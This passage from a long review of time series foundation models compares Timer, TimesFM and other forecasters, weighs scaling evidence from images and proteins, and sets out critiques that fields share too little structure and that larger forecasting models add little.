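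All of these results come after adaptation. Without it, more pre-training data did not always lower the error. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Timer on seven datasets without changing the weights. They had trained the first on their own collection, and the second on that collection plus 15.9 billion hourly readings of energy use in buildings. The extra data lowered the error by 6% to 28% on all four hourly datasets, but raised it by 10% to 12% on all three datasets with 10- or 15-minute intervals. The third version, trained on 28 billion observations from many fields, did much better on one of the 15-minute datasets, but its error on weather was a third higher than that of the first version, which had the least data. Liu and colleagues describe the link between pre-training scale and zero-shot accuracy as "relatively weak" across all the models they compared, including those of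 other groups.

The split by sampling interval fits the result with TimesFM's artificial series. In both cases the model gained from data with the right number of steps per day, and the field the data came from mattered less. A patch of 96 readings covers four days of hourly data but only one day of 15-minute data, so sixteen billion more hourly readings could easily have biased the model towards the wrong cycle.

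The Tsinghua group's answer was more data. According to their project page, *Timer (Large Time-Series Model)*, the successor Timer-XL trained on 260 billion observations.

### TimesFM without any adaptation

Das and colleagues made a bolder claim for TimesFM, because they did not adapt it at all in their main tests. The model has 200 million parameters and was trained in two days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The listed parts of its corpus add up to about 380 billion observations, and 98% of these are hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages. The rest is mostly artificial data, with some search volumes from Google Trends and a few public datasets. Das and colleagues gave equal weight to hourly, daily, weekly and monthly series, so the sampling was more even than these totals suggest. Still, TimesFM forecast hospital, tourism and electricity series after training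 on real data that came mostly from web traffic.

They tested it on 18 datasets from the Monash archive and on eight well-known single series from the Darts software library. The scores are average errors relative to those of a forecast that repeats the last value, so lower is better.

| Method | Fitted to each dataset? | Monash | Darts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | No | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3 continuing the digits as text | No | 0.97 | 0.49 |
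| N-BEATS, a neural network | Yes | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ARIMA, a classical statistical method | Yes | 0.94 | 0.52 |

On Monash, a frozen model matched the best methods that had trained on each dataset. Its small lead over N-BEATS is within the margin of error, and N-BEATS leads if the scores are combined with an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one. For a few datasets, Das and colleagues chose the context length that worked best on the training portion. They describe all 18 test datasets as held out, but one of them, hourly road traffic, has the same name as a dataset in the training corpus.

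On Darts, where each dataset is one series, careful classical modelling did at least as well as TimesFM. ARIMA's average error on the airline passenger series was 24, and TimesFM's was 63. GPT-3 did best, but these series appear in so many tutorials that they may have been in its training data.

In another test, Das and colleagues fine-tuned TimesFM's input and output layers on 10% of the electricity-transformer data and compared it with a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had adapted in the same way. TimesFM's error was 19% lower on one of the four datasets, 12% lower on another and about the same on the other two. Training on text therefore gave GPT-2 no advantage over a model trained on time series, as one would expect if the pre-training method carries over but the knowledge in a language model's weights does not.

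The evidence on size is thin. Das and colleagues trained models with 17, 70 and 200 million parameters and plotted the Monash error against the computation used, at seven points. The error fell with each increase in computation. Unlike Timer's curves, this one measures zero-shot forecasts, which makes it more relevant to transfer. But the points with the most computation all come from the largest model, so the plot cannot separate the effect of size from that of longer training. All three models used the same corpus, so the study does not test the effect of data quantity either. Das and colleagues call the study preliminary and fitted no formula to the results.

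### How TimesFM improved while staying small

*Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) lists Google's early TimesFM releases at 200 million parameters in February 2024, 500 million that December and 200 million again in September 2025. Language models, by contrast, went from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion in little more than a year. If size were the main way to improve forecasts, one would expect Google to have kept making TimesFM larger.

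Jain and Sen (2026) announced the newest release in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026. It has 330 million parameters and trained on more than a trillion observations, nearly three times as many as the original. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), an independent comparison with classical methods, reports that it has 20 layers, a width of 1,280 and 16 attention heads. These numbers are the same as in the 2024 model. Other developers have built larger models. The largest version of Time-MoE, another decoder-only forecaster, has 2.4 billion parameters, of which 1.1 billion are active at a time, according to *UniCA* (2025).

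The largest changes in TimesFM-3 are to the inputs it accepts. Earlier versions processed one series at a time, whereas TimesFM-3 can process several together by alternating between layers that process the past of each series and layers that combine information from different series at the same moment. For a covariate with known future values, such as a calendar of promotions, each token also includes patches from the future. In an example from Jain and Sen, the model learns from past sales how much promotions help and forecasts a rise of about 20% on each day with a planned promotion.

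TimesFM-3 also adds blank tokens for the whole horizon and fills them all in during a single pass, instead of generating the forecast one patch at a time as earlier versions did. This is faster and avoids feeding early errors back into the input. The model is still a decoder-only network with a causal mask along time, but it no longer generates its output step by step as GPT does.

Jain and Sen report that Google's model has the best average rank of any pre-trained model on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, for both point and probabilistic forecasts. It matched or beat its competitors even without covariates and related series, so the gain does not come only from extra inputs. But Google changed the data, the network and the forecasting method together, so it is unclear from the rankings which change mattered most.

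People who think the recipe carries over can count TimesFM-3 as a success, because a general model got better with more data and can be run cheaply. But it provides little evidence about scaling. The TimesFM models stayed between 200 and 500 million parameters for two and a half years, so they can't show what billions would do. Toto 2.0's developers trained a range of sizes with one recipe to test this directly.

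### Power laws for pictures, video and mathematics

Much of the confidence in scaling comes from older work on data that is not language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained decoder-only transformers to predict the next token in images, videos and mathematics problems. They turned a picture into a sequence by listing the red, green and blue values of each pixel, row by row, so that every token was a whole number from 0 to 255. In each domain the loss followed the same formula:

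L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the floor. Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the randomness in the data itself, and the other term, the reducible loss, as the distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones. This interpretation assumes an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the real probabilities exactly. The last two columns below follow from their fitted constants.

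| Data | Floor (nats per token) | α | Reducible loss at 1 billion parameters | Cut in reducible loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 15% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 9% |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 10% |

On the 8 × 8 images, growing the model from one million parameters to one billion lowers the total loss from 3.22 to 3.14. That drop of less than 3% would look flat on most charts, but it is about four-fifths of the loss that further learning could remove. Someone who believes in scaling for time series can argue that when a forecasting curve seems to have levelled off, its small remaining gains are also a large share of the loss that learning could remove.

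Henighan and colleagues also replaced the output layer of each image model and trained the model to name the object in a picture. Classification improved as a power law in the size of the original model, even among models whose loss on predicting pixels had almost stopped falling. The last small improvements in pixel prediction were evidently still useful for classification.

The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so these laws mostly describe performance on familiar data. Mathematics was the exception, because Henighan and colleagues could generate problems harder than any in training. Larger models scored higher on these problems, but only because they did better at the training level. Among models that did equally well at that level, size made no further difference. If the same holds for forecasting, scale would improve transfer only by improving performance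 on the kind of data seen in training.

Pictures also have the advantage of a shared vocabulary, which time series lack. A red value of 200 is the same brightness in every photograph, whereas a scaled reading has no fixed meaning across series. The image results therefore show that next-token training does not depend on words, but not that it can work without a shared vocabulary.

### When a lower loss stops helping

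More recently, the pattern seen in language reappeared almost as strongly in proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and since there are about 20 common kinds, biologists write it as a string of letters. Bhatnagar et al. (2025) introduced ProGen3, a family of generative models with up to 46 billion parameters, in *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*. They derived scaling laws for the best use of computation, as Hoffmann and colleagues had for text, and trained the largest model on 1.5 trillion amino acids. Scaling also had a practical benefit, since larger models produced viable proteins from a wider range of families in laboratory tests.

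The causal design has also done well with proteins. Many biologists use masked models, which fill in hidden letters, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. *No Generation without Representation* (2026) presents Proust, a causal model that came within 0.01 of the masked model ESM2-650M in rank correlation with laboratory results, using 1/62 of the training computation. The paper attributes this efficiency to network designs from recent language models, so next-token prediction may have contributed little to it.

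But predicting the effects of mutations is also where making models larger stopped helping. The usual method needs no extra training. The model assigns a probability to each mutated protein, and researchers check whether the more probable ones work better in the laboratory. A blog survey of the field, *protein lms* (2026), describes a family of masked models that kept getting better at predicting amino acids as they grew, while their accuracy on downstream tasks peaked at about 110 million parameters and then fell. In the ESM-2 family, accuracy peaked at 650 million.

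Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, confirmed that performance declines beyond a certain model size and investigated why. As Hou explains in *pLM fitness prediction*, larger models tend to give natural proteins a higher probability. When that probability becomes extreme, a model rates nearly all mutations of the protein as equally good or equally bad, so it can no longer rank them. Prediction works best when the model gives the unmutated protein a moderate probability.

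More data did not reliably help protein language models either. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, compared 14 models trained the same way, each on a different yearly snapshot of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy rose and fell from year to year, and it dropped between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences. The best model's average correlation with laboratory results was 0.38. Fitting a simple regression to the models' internal vectors with 10% of the laboratory measurements raised it to 0.52. For one well-studied bacterial protein, though, more data raised the correlation from about 0.25 to over 0.6.

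Pugh et al. (2025), in *From Likelihood to Fitness*, eliminated the plateau without retraining the models by correcting their probabilities for biases in which species and protein families the databases contain. The largest models then became the most accurate. If this result holds generally, the larger models had learned what was needed, but researchers were extracting it in the wrong way.

Forecasting should suffer less from this problem, because forecasting models are already pre-trained to forecast. Protein models normally learn from laboratory results only if researchers train them further, as Bhatnagar et al. did to improve predictions of how well mutated proteins work. Even in forecasting, a lower average loss over billions of Wikipedia page views does not guarantee better forecasts of one hospital's admissions, and Timer's zero-shot results on weather got worse as its corpus grew.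 Performance on language tasks is also less predictable than loss curves suggest. Spinner and colleagues cite an analysis by Lourie and colleagues in which only 39% of 46 tasks improved predictably with scale.

### What the view commits its holders to

If the language recipe carries over to time series, it should be possible to predict a large model's error from the errors of smaller ones, including on datasets from outside the training sources. A flat error curve would not clearly refute this, because the models could already be close to the lowest error that noise in the data allows. A fair test therefore needs some series for which that minimum is known, such as artificial ones with a known amount of noise, and on those a larger model has to get measurably closer to it.

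If time series from different fields share shapes, pre-training on other fields should lower the error on a new one, and adding a field to the corpus should not keep making forecasts worse elsewhere once the model is large enough to learn both. If adding hourly data still makes larger models less accurate on 15-minute data, the two interfere with each other more than they help. A frozen model should also be nearly as accurate as models trained on the target series when tested on measurements from after its training data ends, which it cannot have seen. A longer history should improve its forecasts without any change to the weights, much as more worked examples helped GPT-3.

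The claim about the recipe itself is harder to state because developers keep changing the recipe. If next-token prediction is what matters, it should beat other training objectives in a matched comparison. Defenders would also have to say whether TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0, which both fill in masked stretches, still count as examples of the recipe.

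## The case that series from different fields share too little

Some researchers think that time series from rivers, shops and servers have too little in common for a model to transfer what it learns from one to another. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) state this view most directly in *Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error*, which they posted in February and have since revised.

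### Modality and container

Dai and colleagues distinguish a modality from a container. A modality is a kind of data with regularities that hold regardless of source. Text and images qualify, because words keep roughly the same meaning across documents and the same laws of optics apply to every photograph. A time series is a container, a format that can hold any repeated measurement, so the same pattern can have different causes in different fields. Traders cause a spike in a share price, electrical activity in the muscle causes one in a heart recording, and friction causes one in a turbine's vibration. If a battery sensor's reading drops to zero and stays there, the sensor has probably come loose, whereas a shop's sales drop to zero every night at closing time.

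If series from different fields share little, a model trained on all of them can learn only what they have in common, which may be little more than how to smooth a curve. Dai and colleagues claimed in the abstract of their paper's first version that such models "degenerate into expensive 'Generic Filters'". In the revised version, they call this an open hypothesis.

Their position is also narrower than the title suggests. They support large models for groups of related fields, such as electricity load and road traffic, which share daily cycles. They accept that zero-shot forecasts are useful for a new series with little history, because a generic starting point is better than a guess. Once measurements arrive steadily, they expect a small model trained on the series itself to do better.

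These are large concessions. If fields shared nothing, a general model would not help with a new series either. If load and traffic can share a model, we need experiments to find out how far the sharing extends. In Timer's case, it extended from energy series to weather.

### The symmetry argument

Dai and colleagues also try to prove their point mathematically. They define a symmetry as a change to the data that doesn't change its meaning. A cat moved slightly to the left in a photograph is still a cat, so a model that uses this symmetry doesn't have to learn about cats separately for every position. The symmetries of a field form a group G. A model can treat all inputs that G turns into one another as a single point, so it only has to learn about the space X/G, which is smaller than the space X of all possible inputs.

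A model of every field can use only the symmetries that hold in all of them. Dai and colleagues argue that there are none, except the trivial one of changing nothing. Multiplying a series by a constant is harmless for share returns, but in a heart recording it changes the height of the beats, which can be a sign of disease. They add a result from control theory that for any sequence of numbers, there is some linear system that produces it. So a universal model can't rule out any series and has to learn over the full space, which has one dimension for every reading.

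They then state a lower bound on the number of training examples N that a model needs to reach an error of ε in a space of d dimensions:

N ≥ Ω(1/ε^d)

The symbol Ω means "at least proportional to". With a context of 512 readings and an error of 0.1, N is on the order of 10^512, which is far more data than anyone could collect.

### Why the proof fails

The same reasoning would imply that image models cannot work. A group of symmetries can remove only as many dimensions as the group has. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Horizontal and vertical shifts account for two dimensions, and rotation, zoom and brightness account for three more, which leaves 3,067. Image models still work because real pictures fill only a tiny part of the remaining space. Statistical regularities confine them to it, such as neighbouring pixels tending to have similar colours and objects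 having continuous outlines. Time series can share such regularities without having any exact symmetry in common.

The heart recording example is also about diagnosis, not forecasting. Converting the recording from millivolts to microvolts multiplies every value by 1,000, and should do the same to a sensible forecast. The same is true of changing the units of share prices or electricity load. Chronos builds in this symmetry by dividing each series by its average size.

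The control theory result shows that every sequence is possible, but forecasting depends on which sequences are likely. Language models work even though, for any string of letters, some computer program can print it. In the earlier example, where each reading is 0.9 times the last one plus noise, any path is possible, but a reading of −1 is followed by a reading above 1 only about once in 150,000 times. If the readings were independent, with the same spread, this would happen about one time in six. A model can learn that difference from data.

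The bound on training examples covers the worst case, in which a learner must handle functions so irregular that examples from one region give almost no information about the next. TimesFM forecast unfamiliar datasets well after training on a negligible fraction of 10^512 observations, so real series must be much easier to learn than the worst case.

### One history, two possible processes

A defender of universal models could answer that a large network has room for many specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network sends each input to some of several sub-networks, so one could handle finance and another could handle machinery. Dai and colleagues reply that the router sees only numbers, and different fields can produce the same numbers. Their example is the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It could be a share price that drifts upwards by a constant c with random noise:

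x(t+1) = x(t) + c + noise

Or it could be a controlled machine approaching a target of 10, with a constant α between 0 and 1:

x(t+1) = αx(t) + (1 − α) × 10

The example doesn't work as stated. In the machine, the distance to the target is multiplied by α at every step. Going from 1 to 2 cuts the distance from 9 to 8, so α must be 8/9, and the next reading is 2.89 instead of 3.

| Reading number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
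|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 1 per step, without noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Approach to 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.89 | 3.68 | 4.38 | 9.04 |

A weaker version of the point still holds. If the measurements are off by about one unit, a model can't identify from five of them which of the two processes produced the series, and the right forecast depends on which one did. But by the twentieth reading the paths are far apart. An uncertain model also doesn't have to average the two futures, as Dai and colleagues suggest it must. A model trained on squared error will average them, but one that outputs a full distribution, like Chronos, can give some probability to each.

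Two of the four critics, Xilin Dai and Qiang Xu, later helped test what a longer history adds. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, generated artificial series from pairs of opposite rules. For example, a high reading tends to be followed by another high one under one rule and by a low one under the other. They made the last 96 readings identical under both rules, so a model could identify the rule only from earlier readings. They gave these series to TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2, newer versions of the models described earlier, without changing the models' weights. Both models' forecasts improved in every test condition when the history grew from 96 readings to 2,048.

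The models did not use all the evidence, though. With 512 readings, a program that was given the two candidate rules and only had to choose between them made almost no errors, while TimesFM made substantial ones. The ambiguity that worries Dai and colleagues therefore comes partly from a shortage of data and partly from a weakness of current models.

### What happens when fields are mixed

The critics' better evidence comes from experiments on negative transfer, where adding training data from one field makes forecasts in another worse. In *Delphyne*, Ding, Mittal and Gopal (2025) trained three small transformers. They trained one only on sums of waves, another only on artificial series with the volatility of financial markets, where large moves tend to follow large moves, and the third on half of each. On both kinds of series, the mixed model's loss was about 0.03 nats higher than that of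 the model trained only on that kind.

A poorly trained network could explain that, so Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison using standard Bayesian statistics and no neural network. They fitted wave data once with the correct equations for waves and once with a mixture of the wave and volatility equations. The mixture's mean squared error was about 6.5% higher. Allowing for a process that isn't there makes forecasts less accurate, even when the forecaster knows both sets of equations.

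They saw the same effect in Delphyne, their full-sized model. Adding financial data to its pre-training made its zero-shot forecasts of electricity transformer readings worse. After fine-tuning on the transformer data, the versions pre-trained with and without financial data performed about equally well. In these experiments, then, negative transfer was modest, and fine-tuning mostly reversed it. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* also reports that zero-shot ability depends heavily on which fields the pre-training data covered.

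In *Position: The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) add that the error in learning how a process behaves shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of time the record covers. Halving the error takes a record four times as long, and measuring every minute instead of every hour hardly helps. This is a serious limit when learning from a single series. Pre-training is meant to get around it by learning from other series as well, so whether the limit holds depends on whether series from different fields share enough, which is the question in dispute.

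Ma and colleagues also found that the winners of forecasting competitions relied on hand-built features, standard machine learning and human judgement rather than general-purpose forecasting networks. But all three competitions they list were about financial markets, which are probably the hardest case for a general model. They also concede that classical methods such as ARIMA hold up well across fields because they use general properties that most series share. If a formula with a few parameters works for both tourism and electricity, the two fields have some structure in common, even if it is simple.

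Dai and colleagues also cite *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which does not support them. They cite it for the claim that as models grow, accuracy on familiar data improves while generalisation to other data "actively degrades". But Yao and colleagues report in their abstract that the loss scales similarly on familiar and unfamiliar data, and by one of their measures larger models improved more on unfamiliar data. They also found that the special design features of Moirai and Chronos helped mainly on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, plain transformers gained more from size than Moirai did, though Moirai did not get worse as it grew.

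### Interventions that the history does not record

Dai and colleagues make a stronger argument about outside events. A price cut, a new law or a broken pump can change a series without any warning in its past values. A model given only those values therefore has some error from these interventions that it cannot eliminate, a limit Dai and colleagues call the Autoregressive Blindness Bound.

Suppose a shop sells 100 units on an ordinary day and 160 on a promotion day, and the owner picks promotion days at random, one day in five. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 112. It is 12 too high on four days out of five and 48 too low on the fifth, so the average squared error is 576, which gives a root-mean-square error of 24 units. Neither ten more years of sales data nor a larger model would reduce this error.

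But if the promotions always fall on a Friday, a model can learn the pattern from the history, and the error disappears. So the floor depends on how much of the intervention's effect can't be predicted from the history. Dai and colleagues say it is proportional to the intervention's size and variance, which is too simple, because a huge promotion every Friday adds nothing to it. In the abstract of the first version, they claimed to prove that models using only history "cannot predict intervention-driven regime shifts". In an appendix to the revised paper, they limit the claim to shocks unlike anything in the past and admit that some readers may find the bound obvious. They defend it as an answer to people who believe that enough data can replace knowledge of future interventions.

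The bound is correct in that form, but it isn't an argument against universal models in particular. A small model trained only on this shop's sales would have the same average squared error of 576, and so would a large model trained only on shops. Dai and colleagues present the trouble with interventions as a consequence of mixing fields, but that doesn't follow from the bound.

They also want researchers to stop ranking models by zero-shot accuracy and instead measure time to recovery, which is the number of steps after a sudden change until a model's error returns to its earlier average. If the average error was 5 before the change and the next errors are 40, 20, 9 and 4, the time to recovery is four steps. One lucky forecast can end the count early, so they suggest also measuring how many changes a system detects. The statistician Rob Hyndman, who is not a party to this dispute, points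 out in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026) that benchmarks rarely report how models cope with structural breaks, and that an average over many fields can hide poor results in the one a business cares about.

Dai and colleagues propose replacing a universal model with a system that has separate parts for reading outside information, deciding how to respond and making the forecast. In one of the four versions they sketch, a large, frozen time series model or a language model makes the forecast and a small controller corrects its errors, so their alternative can still use general pre-training.

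### A practitioner's objection

In March 2026, the blogger shakoist made a more practical version of the case in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*. Shakoist, who had built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and the payments company Stripe, argued that general models solve the wrong problem.

On this account, much of a forecaster's work is deciding what to forecast. Predicting a share's return directly is close to impossible, so a trading firm might forecast the ratio between the share's price and that of a commodity the company depends on, because that ratio tends to return to a normal level. Amazon forecast units per customer as well as total units. Stripe took nearly a year to define the right groups of customers to follow. Forecasters make these decisions before a model receives the finished series.

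shakoist also thinks that most series have little structure left to learn. On fev-bench, the essay puts the best models' error at 35% to 40% below the seasonal naive forecast's. (According to *t0*, TimesFM-3, which came out after the essay, reaches 48.7%.) And benchmark series are ones that somebody thought worth collecting and cleaning, so they are tamer than the data inside a company. Some of the gain may come from learning that forecasts shouldn't explode. A badly specified ARIMA model can predict growth of 10,000%, whereas a model pre-trained on ordinary series has learned that this almost never happens. That would still be useful knowledge to transfer, but it is a long way from discovering hidden patterns.

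The essay's main example is a set of 1.7 million series, many of them short and noisy. With help from GPT-5 Pro, shakoist wrote a model that fits each series with exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values more weight, and pulls the estimates towards an overall average. The company used the model for about 800,000 series and a simple weighted average for the small, noisy ones. The model had about 4 million parameters, or roughly five per series, and a person could inspect each of them. Pulling noisy estimates towards a common average is itself a way of learning from other series, and is close to the shared model for related data that Dai and colleagues support.

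Shakoist expects the winning approach to be a general AI agent for each forecasting problem. The agent would look up the business context, choose what to forecast, search for a suitable structural model (a small one with explicit parts such as trend and season), fit it and explain the choice. In a reply to a reader, shakoist called this a "five year prediction" and granted that attention models with covariates are probably hard to beat at forecasting well-behaved series one step ahead. In the essay, shakoist also accepts general models for people who just need a decent forecast quickly. Shakoist argues mostly from experience, and doesn't compare the custom model with a pre-trained one on the same 1.7 million series or explain how anyone would check that an agent had picked the right structure.

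### What covariates and text can supply

Both Dai and colleagues and shakoist object to models that use only past values, but newer models can also use covariates. The t0 report compares t0-alpha's forecasts with and without them. On 30 fev-bench tasks where some covariates are known in advance, adding covariates raised the model's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast from 36.7% to 43.0%. For German electricity prices, adding the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind power cut the loss by 51%. Shifting those covariates by 16 hours roughly doubled the loss, so the model was using their timing. But on 11 of the 30 tasks, covariates made the forecasts worse, by up to 15%.

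shakoist anticipated this reply and rejected it: "covariates are not a replacement for structural specifications". With a short history, a flexible model has too few examples to work out what a promotion does, while an expert can write the effect into the model.

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests almost exactly this. Its series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with added covariates whose effects are known. In each task, a model is given a history of events that changed the covariates and must forecast the series under one more event. The new event sometimes repeats an old one and sometimes pushes the covariates beyond anything in the history. Each forecast is scored by how much it reduces the error compared with repeating the last value.

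Covariates reduced every model's error on repeated events, by 48% to 85%. On new events, the results ranged from a 7% increase in error to a 50% reduction. Having more past events helped, as we would expect from shakoist's argument about short histories. Covariates can therefore remove much of the error from unseen interventions when something similar has happened before, but much less of it when the event is new.

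The ranking of the models does not fully support any side of this debate. Two general language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first with overall reductions of 72.5% and 70%, after reading the numbers as text. The best time series models, including TimesFM-3, reached 61% to 65%. The language models' lead favours shakoist's bet on general AI, but they forecast the numbers directly, which is the one task Dai and colleagues say they should not be given. Small explicit models did badly. Linear regression's reduction fell from 49% on repeated events to −7% on new ones, although it was an untuned baseline and an expert would have chosen its form more carefully.

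### The critics' later results

The study that Xilin Dai and Qiang Xu joined after their critique, published in October 2026, covers 21 pre-trained models. Dai, Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models make smaller errors, especially with long histories, and say this gives developers "empirical support for pretraining larger models". They cite the category-error paper as one of several critiques and do not withdraw it. The two positions are partly compatible, because average accuracy could improve with size even if fields share only simple patterns. The study's findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that bigger models mainly memorise.

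The newer study also bears on the claim that a small model trained on the series itself should win once there is enough data. Dai, Liu and colleagues trained two such models, DLinear and PatchTST, on between 1,024 and 8,192 past readings and gave frozen pre-trained models the same history as input. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, PatchTST's error fell from 0.885 to 0.833 times that of the seasonal naive forecast as the history grew. The pre-trained models' average error was lower at every length, though the gap with PatchTST narrowed. Both small models could use only the latest 96 readings for each forecast, and neither had built-in knowledge of the field the series came from, so a specialist of the kind shakoist describes might still have beaten every model tested.

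## The case that pre-training helps but larger models add little

Supporters of a more moderate position accept that a frozen model can forecast unfamiliar series well, as the critics' own later experiments suggest. But they think time series differ from language in that better training data, a longer history and covariates improve a forecasting model more than extra parameters do.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim. In *The Few Govern the Many*, they report that larger time series models are often no better than smaller ones and sometimes worse. They call this the scaling paradox.

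### Errors that rise with size

Qiu and colleagues began with published scores on six standard datasets. The large version of a model called Sundial was 3% to 5% more accurate than the small one on two datasets and about the same on the others. The large version of Moirai was less accurate than the small one on four of the six.

They then trained two families of their own, each in four sizes. One family is decoder-only, starts from random weights, and has 85 million, 128 million, 600 million or 1.73 billion parameters. The other reuses a language model, GPT-2 for the two smaller sizes and the newer Qwen-3 for the two larger ones. Most of that model stays frozen, and training updates between 4 million and 320 million parameters. Every model takes 336 past values and forecasts the next 96.

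In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each dataset. In another, they trained a single copy of each model on 41 datasets at once and also tested it on eight datasets left out of training. The table gives the mean squared error for the three larger sizes.

| Family and training | Tested on | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, one dataset at a time | familiar datasets | 0.2286 | 0.2482 | 0.2540 |
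| From scratch, 41 datasets | familiar datasets | 0.2257 | 0.2496 | 0.2543 |
| From scratch, 41 datasets | unseen datasets | 0.777 | 0.815 | 0.872 |
| Language model, one dataset at a time | familiar datasets | 0.2226 | 0.2784 | 0.2846 |
| Language model, 41 datasets | familiar datasets | 0.2367 | 0.2263 | 0.2233 |
| Language model, 41 datasets | unseen datasets | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.749 |

In the family trained from scratch on 41 datasets, the 1.73-billion-parameter model's error was 13% higher than the 128-million-parameter model's on familiar data and 12% higher on unseen data. Training on more varied data did not reverse the trend in this family, but it did in the language-model family. There, error rose by 28% with size when the models trained on one dataset at a time, but fell by 6% when they trained on all 41. Size still made no difference to the language models' error on the unseen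 datasets.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the share of each training set they used from 20% to 100%. More data helped both small and large models, and the gap between them did not consistently narrow.

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, larger models "do NOT achieve better performance". In the 2026 version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Revealing Scaling Paradox in Large-scale Time Series Models*, the wording became "do NOT always achieve better performance".

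### A few layers do most of the work

To find out why size did not help, Qiu and colleagues looked at how much each layer changes its input vectors. In most layers of the large models, the output was nearly the same as the input. Each layer also runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and these are meant to pick up different relationships. In the 28-layer models, the heads within a layer mostly attended to the same positions.

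They combined the two measurements into an importance score for each layer:

I = (1 − R) × (1 − S)

R is the average similarity between a layer's output and the outputs of the layers before it, with the nearest layers counting most. S is the average similarity between the layer's heads. A layer with R = 0.95 and S = 0.9 scores 0.005, while one with R = 0.6 and S = 0.5 scores 0.2, or 40 times as much. The layers that change the vectors least score zero. Qiu and colleagues always kept the first and last layers, because these convert between the series and the network's internal vectors. They also kept the highest-scoring layers, deleted the rest and fine-tuned what remained.

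The pruned networks were usually more accurate than the full ones. Pruning removed three-quarters of the layers from the 1.73-billion-parameter model trained on 41 datasets. The model then ran 2.7 times faster, and its error on familiar data fell from 0.254 to 0.224. The largest language-model version, trained on single datasets, kept 21% of its layers, and its error fell from 0.285 to 0.219. Where pruning raised the error, it did so by about 1% at most.

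Qiu and colleagues repeated the procedure on eight published models. They removed about 64% of the layers from four forecasters built on GPT-2, and about 73% from Sundial, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. The pruned versions did at least as well as the originals in most comparisons. TimesFM lost 81% of its layers, and its average error on hourly readings from electricity transformers fell from 0.415 to 0.410.

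These results don't show that the deleted layers were useless, because the remaining layers had to learn to compensate for them. On the same readings, skipping the fine-tuning step raised the pruned Sundial's error by 18% and that of one pruned GPT-2 forecaster by 46%. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the four published time series models both with and without pruning, so that comparison is fair. They describe no matching extra training for the full networks in their own two families, so part of the gain there may come from the additional training.

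Qiu and colleagues also deleted the same number of layers at random from three of the GPT-2 forecasters. The randomly cut networks beat the full ones in two of the three cases, although deleting layers by score worked better still. Much of the benefit therefore came from fitting a smaller network to a small dataset.

Redundancy alone also cannot explain why the larger forecasters did worse. Qiu and colleagues point out that large language models contain many redundant parameters too, and those models still improve as they grow.

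### Too little data for the largest networks

The most likely cause is a shortage of data. The nine datasets in the first experiment hold about 33 million observations in total, and the smallest of the transformer datasets has 122,000. A model with 1.73 billion parameters has about 14,000 for each observation in that dataset, far more than it would need to memorise the training set.

The mixed corpus has up to 6 billion observations, which is much more but still little for a network of this size:

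| Model | Parameters | Observations | Observations per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Small | 128 million | 6 billion | 47 |
| From scratch, Base | 600 million | 6 billion | 10 |
| From scratch, Large | 1.73 billion | 6 billion | 3.5 |
| Toto 2.0, largest | 2.45 billion | 5.04 trillion | about 2,060 |

Qiu and colleagues start a new patch every eight time steps, so their largest model had about 0.4 distinct patches per parameter. The largest Toto 2.0 model had 64 patches per parameter. That figure counts all readings processed in training and may include repeats, but repetition could hardly explain so large a difference. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Nobody has shown that the same ratio applies to patches, but even Qiu and colleagues' 128-million-parameter model was well below it, with about 6 patches per parameter. Data per parameter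 fell as their models grew, so the experiment tests the effect of enlarging the network without adding data.

A shortage of data would normally flatten a scaling curve rather than turn it upwards, so training problems may have contributed. Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0001, for every model size. Larger networks often need a lower rate, so one that suits 85 million parameters may be too high for 1.73 billion. They also left out the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, and ran each experiment with only one random seed. On the mixed corpus, training lasted at most three passes through the data and stopped after one pass without improvement. The pruning result fits this explanation, because the largest model became about as accurate as the smallest after pruning and more training, so it had not already learned all it could from its data.

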